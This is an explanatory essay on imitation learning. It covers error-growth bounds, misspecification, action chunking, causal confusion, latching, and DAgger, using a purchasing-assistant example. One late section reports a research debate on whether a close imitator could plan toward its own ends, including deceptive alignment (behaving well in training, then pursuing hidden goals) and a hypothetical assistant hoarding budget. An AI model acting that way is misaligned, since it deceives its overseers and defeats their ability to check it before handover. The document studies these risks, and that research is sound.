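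shortfall in total reward ≤ 8R ln(2|Π|/δ) / n

R is the largest total reward a run can earn, |Π| is the number of candidate policies, and n is the number of recorded runs. The bound holds with probability at least 1 − δ. With a million candidates, 1,000 recorded runs and δ = 0.05, the imitator loses at most about 14% of R, whether a run has 100 steps or 10,000.

The T²ε bound still holds, but the table above kept ε at 0.001 as the runs got longer. If the chance of a slip *per run* stays fixed and slips are spread evenly, the chance per step must fall as runs lengthen.

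The result depends on several conditions, which the purchasing example makes concrete:

- The set of candidate policies contains the demonstrator. Some setting of the assistant's parameters would reproduce the manager exactly, using only what the assistant can see.
- The steps share parameters, meaning that the assistant applies one rule all quarter. If it had a separate rule for the first request, the second request and so on, each rule would get only one example per recorded quarter, and the bound would regain a factor of T.
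- The total reward does not grow with the length of the run. If the company instead scores every request separately, R equals T and the shortfall grows linearly with T. That is still better than quadratic.

Transformers and most other modern imitators share parameters across steps, so parameter sharing is the easiest condition to meet. The first condition is much harder to meet, and I doubt anyone could confirm that it holds for a human demonstrator.

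The guarantee also depends on the number of complete runs demonstrated, and a log of a given size contains fewer runs when each one is longer. A manager who makes 300 decisions a quarter makes 3,600 in three years. That is twelve recorded runs if the assistant will work for a quarter before someone resets it, but only three if it will work for a year. The guarantee for the year is four times weaker if the total reward is fixed, and sixteen times weaker if every request is scored separately. "Independent of horizon" therefore means that longer runs do no harm if the company has just as many of them, but it usually has fewer.

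Foster and colleagues tested the prediction with trained neural networks as demonstrators. Each imitator had the same architecture as its demonstrator, so an exact copy was possible. The gap in performance between imitator and demonstrator did not grow noticeably with the horizon, or length of the run, on a simulated walking figure and an Atari game. It did grow on a task of closing brackets in the right order, where longer sequences require a more complex demonstrator. This result fits the theory, because the set of policies needed to contain the demonstrator grows with the horizon on that task.

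### Why an inconsistent demonstrator is harder to copy

People don't always do the same thing in the same situation, as the two-week retests of survey answers showed. This undermines the argument above, because two runs by the same person would also disagree somewhere, so a disagreement no longer shows that a candidate is bad.

The imitator now has to estimate probabilities. If the manager always approves standing desks, one example settles the matter. If she approves them 90% of the time, 100 examples leave a standard error of 3 percentage points, and it takes 400 to halve that. Errors of this kind shrink with the square root of the number of demonstrations, while for a deterministic demonstrator they shrink in proportion to the number itself. Leaving out constants and minor factors, the bound that Foster and colleagues prove is

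shortfall ≲ √(σ² ln|Π| / n) + R ln|Π| / n

The new quantity, σ², measures how much the demonstrator's inconsistency affects the outcome. A manager who chooses randomly between two equally good keyboards adds nothing to σ², but she adds a lot if she decides just as randomly on a contract worth half the budget.

With a fixed total reward, σ² can't exceed R², so the demonstrator's inconsistency slows learning but doesn't by itself make long runs worse. If each step is rewarded separately, however, the number of demonstrations needed to keep the total shortfall at a given level can grow with the square of the horizon, whereas it grows linearly for a deterministic demonstrator. Foster and colleagues prove that no method can avoid this in the worst case, even one that consults the demonstrator during training. Growth is linear again if no single choice raises or lowers the outcome by much.

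### When no available policy matches the demonstrator

Some of what looks like randomness in a person's decisions comes from information that the imitator lacks. The manager refuses a laptop on Tuesday and approves an identical one on Thursday, because on Wednesday she heard that a new employee was starting. The assistant is misspecified, meaning that none of the policies it could learn reproduces the demonstrator, so more log entries of the same sort would not help.

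Misspecification can bring the horizon back. Suppose that even the best available policy errs on a fraction ε₀ of the demonstrator's states. For deterministic demonstrators and cloning that simply minimizes the number of wrong actions, Foster and colleagues give the bound

shortfall ≲ R·T·(ln|Π| / n + ε₀)

Additional demonstrations shrink the first term in the brackets but do not change ε₀, which is still multiplied by T. The factor of T disappears if the best available policy is close to the demonstrator by a stricter measure that compares the probabilities of whole runs, but a small error rate per step does not establish that.

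Switching to log loss does not always stop errors from growing either. *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier* (2025) treats text generation as a form of imitation, with the text so far as the situation and the next token as the action. When the model class contains the true source of the text, output quality does not depend on length, but when the class is misspecified, meaning it does not contain that source, a model trained with log loss produces worse output as the text gets longer.

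Song, Rohatgi and colleagues (2025), in *To Distill or Decide?*, tested for this effect in simulated robots. Their demonstrators were trained programs that could read the robot's exact state, including its speed. The imitators saw only the last three camera images, which may not contain everything the demonstrator used. The researchers varied the run length from 50 to 450 steps on three tasks, with a walker, a dog and a humanoid, and repeated each combination five times. Behavioral cloning did markedly worse on longer runs, even after they adjusted for run length and ordinary prediction error. DAgger showed the same pattern, but more weakly.

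Foster and colleagues found that horizon had little effect on similar tasks when the learner could copy the demonstrator exactly. Song and colleagues therefore suggest that cloning may deteriorate over long runs more because of misspecification, where an exact copy is impossible, than because of a shortage of data. This is plausible but not settled, because the two papers differ in their tasks and training details, and neither varied the degree of misspecification while holding everything else constant.

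In their model, the damage from missing information depends on how predictable the world is. Suppose each observation is misleading with a small probability δ. If the world is predictable, earlier observations help the imitator work out the true situation, and the total damage can stay on the order of δ however long the run. If the world keeps changing at random, old observations soon become useless, and they construct a case in which the gap between the imitator's runs and the demonstrator's grows in proportion to δT until it reaches its maximum. Purchasing is presumably somewhere in between, since last month's budget helps predict this month's, but last month's gossip may not be informative.

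A longer log would help a company improve its assistant if limited data were the main problem. But if the assistant can't see what the manager sees, recording her phone calls, or at least the reasons she gives, would probably help more than another year of approvals.

### When actions are movements

The results so far count each action as right or wrong, which suits approvals and refusals. But a robot arm's movements vary continuously, and an imitator will almost never match the demonstrator's exactly. Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025), in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, give a simple example in which n clean samples are enough to predict the demonstrator's action to within about 1/n, but the chance of an exact match is zero. The error rate ε is then 1, so a bound of T²ε is useless. The effect of errors over a long run depends on their size and on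 whether the system shrinks or magnifies them.

Simchowitz and colleagues prove that small copying errors can grow exponentially with the length of the run, even when the demonstrator is smooth and deterministic and the system is stable. Stable here means that the effect of any disturbance dies away exponentially, whether or not the demonstrator is in control. The result covers imitators that are also smooth, react only to the current state, and have the same randomness, if any, in every state. For any method that produces such an imitator from recordings alone, there is a system in which the error after deployment for T steps is at least on the order of 1.05ᵀ times the error on the demonstrator's states, up to a ceiling. Over 100 steps, 1.05ᵀ is about 130.

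The proof uses two systems that the imitator can't tell apart. Each system's state has two coordinates, say forward position and sideways position, and the systems differ only in how they respond to sideways movement. In the recordings that matter, the demonstrator moves only forward and back, so the two systems behave identically.

Suppose a small error pushes the imitator sideways, and it responds with a correction of *a* times the displacement. With one choice of the paper's parameters, each step multiplies the displacement as follows:

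| Response to sideways drift | First system (1.4 + a) | Second system (a − 0.9) |
|---|---|---|
| a = −1.4, as the first system's demonstrator would respond | 0 | −2.3 |
| a = 0.9, as the second system's demonstrator would respond | 2.3 | 0 |
| a = −0.25, the best compromise | 1.15 | −1.15 |

Each demonstrator cancels the drift immediately in their own system but would more than double it in the other. The imitator can't tell from the recordings which system is the real one, so the best it can do is a compromise between the two, which lets the drift grow by 15% a step in either system. At that rate, a one-millimeter drift would pass one meter within 50 steps if nothing stopped it.

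Both systems settle down on their own, so an imitator that did nothing would be safe, although it would be a poor copy. The first system settles only because its forward and sideways movements affect each other, and copying the demonstrator's forward and backward corrections cancels that effect. In simulations of a system built on this principle, random actions led to less long-run error than any of the learned policies. As the ordinary cloned policy trained, its error on held-out demonstrations fell while its error after deployment rose. Cowling saw a similar mismatch on a real robot arm, although for partly different reasons.

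Simchowitz and colleagues prove that if a system is unstable without control, like a broom balanced on a hand, the error can double at every step up to a ceiling. They also prove that no method of learning from the recordings alone can prevent this, whatever kind of policy it produces.

These are worst cases, and they depend on recordings that leave out a direction in which errors happen. Simchowitz and colleagues show that simple cloning keeps the deployed error within a factor that grows only linearly with the horizon if the demonstrations are sufficiently spread out around the usual path and the demonstrator reliably steadies the system. Such demonstrations include the demonstrator's response to sideways drift, so the imitator can copy that response.

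A demonstrator who never drifts never shows the imitator how to recover, so a skilled operator's cleanest recordings may be the least useful for teaching recovery. Zhang, Pfrommer and colleagues (2025) prove in *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* that adding random noise to the executed actions in some demonstrations, while recording how the demonstrator responds, can keep errors from growing exponentially even when the system is unstable without control. The demonstrator has to steady the system despite small disturbances, but doesn't have to watch the imitator or label its mistakes.

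The exponential results do not apply directly to a purchasing assistant that only approves or refuses requests, but the lesson about coverage probably does. Before handover, the company could ask the manager to decide some requests under randomly altered budgets, including budgets she would never have allowed. Her answers would show the assistant what she does when things have already gone slightly wrong.

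### What action chunks fix

Most robot policies that learn from people now use action chunking. From a single observation, the policy predicts the next several movements, and the robot carries out some or all of them before the next observation. It seems odd that observing less often helps, since it makes the robot slower to react to surprises.

The usual explanation is that fewer decisions leave fewer chances for errors to compound. Zhang and colleagues support a version of this by proving that long enough chunks avoid exponential error growth if the system is stable on its own, because the system damps small errors while the policy isn't reacting to them. Many robot arms approximately meet that condition, since a separate low-level controller steers the arm toward each commanded position.

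Two papers from August 2026 show that this is only a partial explanation when the demonstrator is human. In *Why Does Action Chunking Improve Behavioral Cloning Performance in Robotic Control?*, Lazzati, Stachowicz and colleagues (2026) compared chunking with a "delayed" policy, which chooses a new action at every step but bases it on an observation from several steps ago. On 90 simulated household tasks with 50 human demonstrations each, an ordinary policy acting on the current image succeeded 68.9% of the time. Chunking raised this to 89.2%, and the delayed policy reached 94.0%. The delayed policy makes as many decisions as the ordinary one, so fewer decisions can't explain the improvement.

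Part of the benefit comes from pauses in the human demonstrations. When opening a drawer, the operators paused at the handle for several steps before pulling. The image hardly changes during the pause, so a policy that uses only the current image can't distinguish the start of the pause from the end, and at any step it may pull too early. A policy that uses an older image can reproduce the timing. In these recordings, the image from ten steps earlier predicted the operator's action better than the current one did.

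Older observations carry less accumulated error because the robot had drifted less when it made them. For smooth, deterministic systems, Lazzati and colleagues prove that the error of a policy using only the current state can grow as fast as 2ᵀ. For both chunked and delayed policies with a lag of k steps, the error grows at most on the order of (k + 1)^(T/k). With k = 10, this limits growth to about 27% a step, compared with 100%. The bound assumes that the policy accurately predicts the demonstrator's later actions from the older observation, which gets harder as k increases.

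A fixed delay did not always match chunking. On a simulated task of assembling a frame and hanging a tool on it, the ordinary policy succeeded 28.0% of the time, the delayed policy 51.6% and chunking 75.2%. Lazzati and colleagues attribute the gap between the delayed policy and chunking to "implicit ensembling". A chunked policy learns to predict each action from the current image and from each of several earlier images, so it resembles a group of slightly different predictors. When they picked the delay at random at every step, which uses all of these predictors without executing any chunks, success rose to 71.8%. Random delays also matched or beat chunking on three tasks with a real robot arm. Combining several separately trained policies raised success on the simulated task to 87.6%.

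*Revisiting Open-Loop Execution in Robotics* (Zeng, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) compared human demonstrators on four simulated tasks with scripted or trained programs that reacted only to information the policy also received. Policies that copied humans did best when they carried out several movements before observing again, while those that copied the programs did best when they observed after every movement. When the researchers gave one scripted program human-like pauses and hidden plans, carrying out several movements at a time became useful again.

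When policies trained on human demonstrations of a table-assembly task had a memory of 16 to 20 past images instead of 2, they did best carrying out only one or two movements before looking again. With 1,000 demonstrations from the scripted program with humanlike habits, the best long-memory policy succeeded 93.2% of the time, slightly more than the best short-memory policy at 90.6%.

The papers differ on how much compounding error matters. Zeng and colleagues judge it less important than the demonstrator's reliance on the past. Lazzati and colleagues found that chunking often helped even on tasks where the demonstrator's behavior depended little on the past, which they attribute partly to reduced compounding. The amount of data may explain the difference, since Lazzati and colleagues had 50 demonstrations per task and Zeng and colleagues mostly had 200 or more. When Zeng and colleagues cut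 the number to 100, compounding error became important in their experiment too. Long memory may also require more data, since Lazzati and colleagues report that policies given the full history usually perform very poorly.

Both papers found that a policy that sees only the present can't fully copy a person who remembers the past, however accurate it is otherwise. Such a policy is misspecified in the sense described above. For example, the purchasing manager might hold every large request for a week to see whether the employee asks again. An assistant that sees the request but not its history can't learn that habit. It will approve some requests on the first day and leave others waiting for months, and training it on a longer log won't change this.

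### Which growth law fits a copied person

Copying errors grow at different rates for different imitators. In the table, T is the horizon, n is the number of recorded runs, and ε is the error rate on the demonstrator's states. Most entries are upper limits or worst cases, so an actual agent may do much better, and developers have to measure how far it diverges at each turn. For an assistant copied from a manager's log, the misspecified case seems the most realistic, because the manager almost certainly uses information that the log leaves out.

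| How the extra cost can grow | What the result assumes | What a copied person is likely to break |
|---|---|---|
| Up to T²ε | Actions are right or wrong, and each step costs at most 1 | Little at handover, but ε goes out of date if her views change |
| Up to uTε′ | ε′ is the error rate in the imitator's own situations, and one slip costs at most u | After handover nobody measures ε′, and some decisions are irreversible |
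| No growth with T for a fixed total reward, or linear growth if every step counts | A deterministic demonstrator whom the imitator could copy exactly, shared parameters, and equally many recorded runs at every length | She is inconsistent, uses unrecorded information, and leaves few long runs |
| No growth with T for a fixed total reward, or up to T/√n if every step counts | As above, but the demonstrator may be inconsistent | She still uses unrecorded information |
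| Proportional to T for a fixed total reward, or to T² if every step counts | The best available policy still errs at a fixed rate | Nothing obvious, which makes this the likeliest case |
| Exponential, up to a ceiling | Continuous actions, a smooth imitator without memory, and narrow demonstrations of an unfavorable system | Her movements vary, which may spread the demonstrations enough to help |
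| At most about T times the error on the demonstrator's states | Continuous actions, widely spread demonstrations, and a demonstrator who steadies the system | A careful person rarely gets into the situations the imitator needs to see |
| Up to about (k + 1)^(T/k) | Chunks or delays of k steps, smooth and deterministic dynamics, and accurate predictions k steps ahead | She reacts to surprises that an old observation doesn't contain |

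## Why matching a person's actions does not settle their reasons

Suppose the manager's purchasing log has a column for budget codes, which a clerk fills in after the manager approves a request. An assistant could predict nearly all the manager's decisions from that column alone by approving requests that have a code and refusing those that don't. It would score almost perfectly on held-out entries from the same log. But new requests have no code yet, so once the assistant made the decisions itself, it would refuse every one.

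An imitator is causally confused when it predicts the demonstrator's actions from something that accompanies them but doesn't cause them. Testing its predictions on more records of the same kind won't expose the problem, because those records contain the same misleading cue.

### How a brake light makes a worse driver

The best-known example comes from *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019). Two identical networks learn to drive from the same recordings, but for one of them the dashboard is covered. The dashboard has a light that comes on whenever the driver brakes. Both networks reach low training error, but the one trained with the dashboard visible learns to brake only when the light is on, while the other learns to brake for pedestrians.

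A wrong rule can still predict a driver's actions well. In an invented example, the driver brakes for 20 consecutive frames in every 200 frames of video. The rule "brake if the brake light is on" fails on the first frame of braking, before the light comes on, and on the first frame afterwards, when it is still lit. The rule is right on the other 198 frames, or 99% of the time. But a car that followed only this rule would never brake, because its light comes on only after it brakes.

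The extra input makes the copy worse here because the light, which always looks the same, is an easier cue than pedestrians, who vary in shape, size and position. Training lowers prediction error, and relying on the light can do that just as well as relying on what caused the braking, even though the light only comes on as a result of it.

De Haan and colleagues tested this on two control tasks and three Atari games, using computer-generated demonstrations. They added the demonstrator's previous action to the imitator's input; in the Atari games, it appeared as a small number on the screen. Imitators with this extra information needed many more demonstrations to perform as well as those without it, or never caught up. In Pong, they predicted held-out actions better than the imitators without it but scored lower when playing the game.

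They also cite an earlier experiment by Wang and colleagues on driving in the video game *Grand Theft Auto V*, in which some imitators received the car's past positions.

| Measure | With past positions | Without |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction error on held-out demonstrations | 0.834 | 0.989 |
| Distance driven | 145 | 269 |
| Interventions | 2.9 | 1.3 |
| Collisions | 6.5 | 3.4 |

The counts of interventions and collisions have wide margins of error, but every driving measure is worse for the imitator that predicted better.

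A purchasing assistant could go wrong in the same way if its inputs include recent decisions. When money is tight, the manager refuses nearly everything for a week, so one refusal predicts another well. If the assistant relies on this cue after handover, one refusal of its own can start a long run of them.

### What the manager knew and the log leaves out

The brake-light network had the pedestrian in its input, but an imitator often can't observe the cause of an action. *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees* (2026) distinguishes between factors hidden only from the imitator and factors hidden from the demonstrator too. The manager's phone calls are the first kind.

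Missing information adds random error, and it may also lead the imitator to rely on a misleading substitute. *Scalable Causal Imitation Learning* (Tagor, Li and Bareinboim, 2026) describes a simulated ant-shaped robot crossing a maze. The demonstrator is a program that receives the direction the robot is facing. The imitator has only a compass, and wind disturbs both the compass and the robot's movements. If an eastward gust swings the compass east and also leads the demonstrator to turn right, the imitator learns to turn right whenever the compass points east. It then steers into walls when the wind changes.

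On tasks like this, methods that used every available input almost never succeeded. Behavioral cloning without the misleading inputs reached 89% of the demonstrator's success rate in a medium-sized maze, where a successful run takes about 300 steps. It reached 71% in a larger maze of about 700 steps and 31% in a humanoid's maze of over 1,000. Errors evidently still compound when the imitator ignores the misleading inputs. Two new methods that also let the imitator practice in the maze averaged about 90%. These results depended on the researchers knowing which inputs the wind affected, and a company with a purchasing log seldom has that kind of knowledge.

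A demonstrator who already has the relevant information also never shows how to find it. In a task from *Teacher-Student Representational Alignment for Reinforcement Learning-Driven Imitation Learning* (Mammadov, Zuidberg Dos Martires and Stork, 2026), an agent collects five boxes in a room. The teacher, a trained program, has the boxes' locations and never has to turn its camera. The student's camera shows only what is in front of it, so the student needs to look around, which no demonstration shows. Likewise, a manager who already knows about every new hire never asks whether a laptop is for one, so her log contains no example of the question.

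Mammadov and colleagues made the teacher easier to copy by training it to act only on information the student would also have. Song and colleagues found that a program trained with extra noise in its movements can also be a better demonstrator. Nobody can retrain the manager like this, but her company could ask her to decide some requests from the file alone. She would then have to ask for what the file leaves out, and the assistant could learn to ask too.

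### Why an imitator repeats itself

Sometimes an imitator could work out the missing information. The manager may know from her calls which supplier is reliable this quarter, and the assistant could find out by placing orders and seeing which arrive on time. To do this it needs a history of orders and deliveries, but after handover the orders in that history are its own.

Imitators in this position often latch, repeating their past actions regardless of the results. *Sequence Model Imitation Learning with Unobserved Contexts* (Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues, 2022) cites reports of latching in steering, braking and acceleration from several driving projects. *Deploying Embodied Model with Online Residual Imitation* (2026) describes a related "inertia problem", in which a driving policy that receives its own speed as input learns that a stopped car stays stopped.

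*Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021) explains latching as self-delusion. The demonstrator who took every action in the training records knew the hidden facts, so each action was evidence about those facts. Once the imitator acts for itself, its guesses enter the history in the same form as the demonstrator's informed choices. A sequence model, which predicts each item from everything before it, then treats its own guess as evidence of something the demonstrator knew.

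### A worked example with five suppliers

The numbers here come from a simulation by Ortega and colleagues, with its five options renamed as suppliers. Only one supplier is reliable this quarter, and all five are equally likely to be it. The manager knows which one it is and sends it 60% of her orders, with 10% going to each of the other four. The reliable supplier delivers 75% of orders on time, and each of the others delivers 25% on time.

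The assistant has learned all these probabilities perfectly but doesn't know which supplier is reliable. It picks supplier C at random, and the delivery is late. By Bayes' rule, the probability of each explanation is proportional to its initial probability times the probability of what happened. If the assistant treats its order as though the manager had placed it, the calculation is

C is reliable: 0.2 × 0.6 × 0.25 = 0.03

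another supplier is reliable: 4 × 0.2 × 0.1 × 0.75 = 0.06

The probability that C is reliable is then 0.03 / 0.09, or 33%, up from 20% before the order. A *late* delivery has therefore made the assistant more confident in C.

The order was only a guess, so the factors 0.6 and 0.1 don't belong in the calculation. Without them the two figures are 0.05 and 0.6, and the probability falls to 7.7%. The gap widens if C keeps delivering late.

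| Late deliveries in a row from C | Probability that C is reliable, if the assistant treats its orders as the manager's | The same, if it treats them as guesses |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 20% |
| 1 | 33% | 7.7% |
| 2 | 50% | 2.7% |
| 3 | 67% | 0.9% |
| 5 | 89% | 0.1% |

Each late delivery should divide the odds that C is reliable by three. But each order from C multiplies those odds by six, because the manager is six times as likely to order from C when C is reliable. The odds therefore double with each late order. After five late deliveries, the assistant's chance of choosing C again has risen from 20% to 54%.

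This is correct as a prediction about the manager. If *she* had ordered from C five times despite late deliveries, C probably would be the reliable supplier. But it is a mistake to use the prediction as a policy for an agent that lacks her information.

Ortega and colleagues show three runs of 20 rounds for each method. In one deluded run, the imitator chose the same wrong option 19 times. In another it settled on the right option, and in the third it mostly repeated a wrong one. When the imitator treated past actions as guesses, it tried more options and generally moved toward the best one.

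In a similar five-option test, Swamy and colleagues found settings in which a cloned imitator still kept its first random choice after 2,000 steps, so it was right only a fifth of the time. This latching is hard to predict, because slightly different settings produced none. Oddly, it was less common when the demonstrator made more errors. The supplier example helps explain why. If the manager sent only 40% of her orders to the reliable supplier and 15% to each of the others, her choices would be weaker evidence. One late delivery would then lower the assistant's confidence in C slightly, from 20% to 18%.

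Swamy and colleagues also tested simulated running robots. The demonstrators were trained programs that knew the target speed, which the imitators had to infer. Imitators trained by behavioral cloning performed worse on average when given the last five time steps, while those trained with DAgger showed no such sharp decline.

### Self-delusion in language models

A language model's output also becomes part of the text it continues. *Limitations of Agents Simulated by Predictive Models* (Douglas, Karwowski and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a model that guesses "Maxwell" as the author of a research paper without having information about who wrote it. In the training data, people who named an author usually had a reason to, so the model may treat its own guess as evidence and build on it in later sentences.

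A second problem arises when a model learns from many people of differing skill. In one example, a card game, a player picks a diamond or a heart in each of three rounds. Three diamonds always win, and starting with a heart wins half the time. A model trained on random players' games, and then told to play like a winner, starts with a heart two times in three, because two-thirds of the winners did. It usually avoids the better opening because most players who tried it went on to make a mistake.

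Douglas and colleagues prove that, in their setting, repeatedly retraining a model on its own actions and their outcomes, without an expert's help, eliminates self-delusion and reduces the second problem. They confirmed the improvement with small models on simple games. Chat assistants are further trained on their own outputs, so they should suffer less from both problems than a purely predictive model would. But the retraining in the proof moves the agent toward whatever actions win. A retrained purchasing assistant might find the reliable supplier quickly but decide less like the manager than it did before.

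Some small language models repeat tool calls that have failed. *Feedback That Backfires* (Gumaan, 2026) tested six models with up to 1.7 billion parameters. When a failed call and its error message appeared in the transcript, the probability that a model would choose the same call again from four candidates rose from 0.06 to 0.54. The call's exact text accounted for 83% of the effect. Telling the models not to repeat the call didn't help, but replacing its text with a description of the failure removed 76% of the effect. These models weren't imitating a particular person, and simple text copying could explain the result without any mistaken inference about what a demonstrator knew. Larger models may behave differently, since the copying effect weakened with size even within this range.

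### What more demonstrations can fix

More demonstrations can stop an agent from relying on a misleading cue if the real cause is visible. The rule "brake when the brake light is on" is wrong at the start of every stop, when the light is still off, so enough recordings should in principle rule it out. But de Haan and colleagues trained networks that reached almost zero error on held-out demonstrations and still relied on the wrong cue.

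It is quicker to intervene by deliberately changing the cue and seeing what happens. De Haan and colleagues trained a single network that could act with any combination of its inputs hidden, then searched for the best combination in one of two ways. They either asked the demonstrator about situations where versions of the network with different inputs hidden disagreed most, or ran those versions and compared their total scores. On the two control tasks, a few targeted questions worked better than DAgger, which needed hundreds of labels on one task and tens of thousands on the other to earn similar rewards. On the Atari games, the questions didn't help, but comparing scores did.

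Scores are still available after handover because nobody has to consult the demonstrator to get them. But choosing by score favors the version that succeeds most, which may not be the version that decides for the manager's reasons.

Later researchers have tried to handle misleading cues with less interaction. *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (2020) addresses cases where the misleading cue is the demonstrator's previous action, using only recordings. Swamy and colleagues doubt that such methods can offer strong guarantees, because they prove that on some tasks an imitator can't recover from its early mistakes without interaction. In *Initial State Interventions for Deconfounded Imitation Learning*, Pfrommer, Bai and colleagues (2023) identify misleading inputs by varying a run's starting conditions, without querying the demonstrator. They applied this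 method to two simple control systems.

Current robots still have this problem. *Deploying Embodied Model with Online Residual Imitation* reports that some general-purpose robot policies tie their actions to the camera's viewpoint and ignore the instruction they receive. It adds that each form of the problem has so far needed its own fix, and that nobody has shown that any fix works on another form. The general alternative is to keep asking the demonstrator, which is expensive.

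Adding more demonstrations doesn't prevent self-delusion. Ortega and colleagues point out that even a dataset with every possible sequence of actions and results would have the same flaw, because someone who knew the hidden facts chose all the actions. They propose having the demonstrator label situations the imitator reached, as DAgger does, but for a different reason. DAgger's usual benefit shrinks if the imitator can predict the demonstrator exactly, but self-delusion remains even then. In 2021 they considered learning from recordings alone an open problem when the demonstrator knew hidden facts, unless developers add assumptions about those facts. Self-delusion is negligible when the imitator's observations reveal most of what the demonstrator knew.

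| What is wrong | Would more records of the same kind help? | What else can help |
|---|---|---|
| The imitator uses a misleading cue, though the real cause is visible | Yes, but perhaps very slowly | Hiding or changing the cue, or asking the demonstrator about cases where possible rules disagree |
| The cause is hidden, and nothing the imitator sees reveals it | No | Recording what the demonstrator knew, or having her decide without it |
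| The cause is hidden, but results gradually reveal it | Not reliably, because the imitator may latch | The demonstrator's labels on situations the imitator reached, or practice with a score |

The budget codes are in the first row, and the company can fix them by deleting a column. The reliable supplier is in the third row, so the company needs to catch any latching before handover.

### Could a close imitator have goals of its own?

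AI safety researchers disagree about a more serious version of this problem. A person's decisions come partly from planning, so an imitator might learn to plan as well, but toward something the person never wanted. David Krueger's 2019 post *Imitation learning considered unsafe?* makes the argument in three steps:

1. A flexible model that favors simple explanations, trained to imitate human decisions, should learn a good approximation of the process behind them, which includes planning.
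2. It probably won't learn exactly the right process.
3. The result might therefore be an AI that plans toward the wrong ends. Such a system would probably also pursue intermediate goals that serve those ends, which could make it dangerous.

Krueger gives the example of an AI that copies a person who plans only a limited number of steps ahead, but has itself learned to plan without that limit. The post is tentative and lists objections to its own argument, such as that small mistakes may be harmless and that developers could choose models that are unable to plan.

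Cohen and Hutter (2025) take the opposite view in *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*. They argue that no human has ever gained total control over humanity, and that very few would accept human extinction if they had such control. An imitator that took control and let humanity die out would therefore imitate people very poorly and be easy to tell from a person. Since an advanced imitator will probably imitate people well, it very probably won't do this.

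They respond directly to Krueger, but to a stronger claim than the one in the post. In their version, the imitator concludes that people act *optimally*, and the optimal way to do almost anything is to seize control of everything first. They reply that nobody's recorded behavior looks like that, so an imitator smart enough to take over the world would notice the difference. It would also be strange for a model to treat people as ordinary humans in most situations and as perfect planners in a few.

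This is convincing against the claim about optimal planning. Krueger's own example is harder to dismiss, because planners with and without a limit can make the same recorded decisions. Suppose the manager's budget has always reset each quarter. The rules "get the most from this quarter's money" and "get the most from all future money" would lead to nearly the same purchases, so no one could tell from the log which rule the manager followed. If the company then let unspent money carry over, an assistant that had learned the second rule might start hoarding it. Cohen and Hutter could reply that broader records of human behavior contain plenty of evidence that people plan within limits. That is plausible for a model trained on a lot of human text, but less so for one trained only on a purchasing log.

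The disagreement therefore depends heavily on how well the imitator matches the person in situations that were not recorded. Cohen and Hutter expect an advanced imitator to match the person well in general. In the discussion under the post, one commenter argued that if the imitator did something the person never would, a capable enough judge could tell the two apart. Krueger replied that imitation this close may be possible one day, but that he was concerned with systems people might try to build in the coming decades.

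Causal confusion and latching support Krueger's second step, since they show that imitators can match recorded actions without learning the process behind them. They are much weaker evidence for the third, because the agents in these experiments drove into walls or repeated a bad choice, and none competently pursued a different goal.

Cohen and Hutter also consider deceptive alignment, in which an imitator behaves well during training so that it can act on its own goals afterwards. This matters at handover because, until then, such an imitator would look the same as one without hidden goals. They adapt the argument from a 2019 paper by Hubinger and colleagues, whose examples concern reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns to earn rewards. In their version, one part of a network predicts what a person would do, and another part, with its own goals, decides whether to pass the prediction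 on.

They reply first that nothing in training gives the second part a reason to believe it lives in a lasting world that its outputs can change. They also reply that, during training, the second part's only useful job is to approve the prediction every time. "A rock could do that," they write, so training should replace it with something simpler or put its capacity to better use. They admit that this argument isn't conclusive and that it depends on how the network is built. Because the argument is about what training tends to produce, a record of good behavior before handover can't confirm it.

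Even if Cohen and Hutter are right that imitators probably won't cause human extinction, a purchasing assistant trained by imitation could still waste its whole budget. They also consider reinforcement learners that plan over the long term much more dangerous than imitators. Most digital twins run on language models that have had some reinforcement learning, so the argument doesn't fully cover them. Developers commonly penalize such a model for straying too far from a purely predictive one. *RL, but don’t do anything I wouldn’t do* (Cohen, Hutter and colleagues, 2025) shows that this penalty may not keep the model close to what a trusted person would do. The argument similarly wouldn't cover an agent that keeps learning after handover.

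Imitators that can still ask for help have a firmer guarantee. *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2022) proves that if an event would have been unlikely with the demonstrator in charge throughout, its probability also has an upper limit when the paper's imitator acts instead. This imitator consults the demonstrator less and less often as it learns, but the guarantee requires her to be available whenever it asks, which she isn't after a complete handover.

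## Corrections from the demonstrator: DAgger and its variants

In DAgger (Dataset Aggregation), the demonstrator labels situations that the imitator reached, so the training data also include examples of how to recover from the imitator's mistakes. Ross and colleagues published the method in 2011, and most later methods for correcting imitators are variants of it.

### How DAgger works

A company could train its purchasing assistant with DAgger like this:

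1. The manager handles one quarter's requests, and the company trains an assistant on her decisions.
2. The assistant handles the next quarter's requests, with the manager's choices sometimes replacing its own.
3. The manager records what she would have done in every situation that came up, even where the company carried out the assistant's choice.
4. The company adds her answers to all the earlier ones and retrains the assistant on the whole collection.
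5. After N rounds of steps 2 to 4, the company keeps the version that does best on a final test.

In round i, the policy that acts is a mixture:

πᵢ = βᵢπ* + (1 − βᵢ)π̂ᵢ

Here π* is the manager's policy, π̂ᵢ is the current assistant's policy, and βᵢ is the chance at each step that the manager's choice takes effect. β usually starts at 1, because there is no assistant yet. After that it can follow any schedule whose average over the rounds tends to 0, such as halving every round or dropping straight to 0.

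While β is above zero, the manager's decisions partly determine which situations appear in the training data. Her influence can last for many rounds when a run has many steps. If β halves every round and a quarter has 300 requests, she still makes at least one decision in 44% of quarters at round 10, and in about 2% at round 15.

### Why the total error grows more slowly

Ross and colleagues prove that, after enough rounds, at least one of the trained policies satisfies

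J(π) ≤ J(π*) + uTε + O(1)

- J(π) is the expected total cost of a run under policy π.
- T is the horizon, and u is again the most that one wrong action can add to the cost if the demonstrator then takes over.
- ε is the error rate of the best single policy the imitator could have learned, averaged over the situations that came up in all the rounds.
- O(1) is an extra cost that doesn't grow with T.

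Behavioral cloning's bound contains T² because its error rate leaves out the situations that follow a mistake. DAgger's ε includes them, so the learner has about an ε chance of making a mistake at each of the T steps, and each mistake adds at most u to the total loss.

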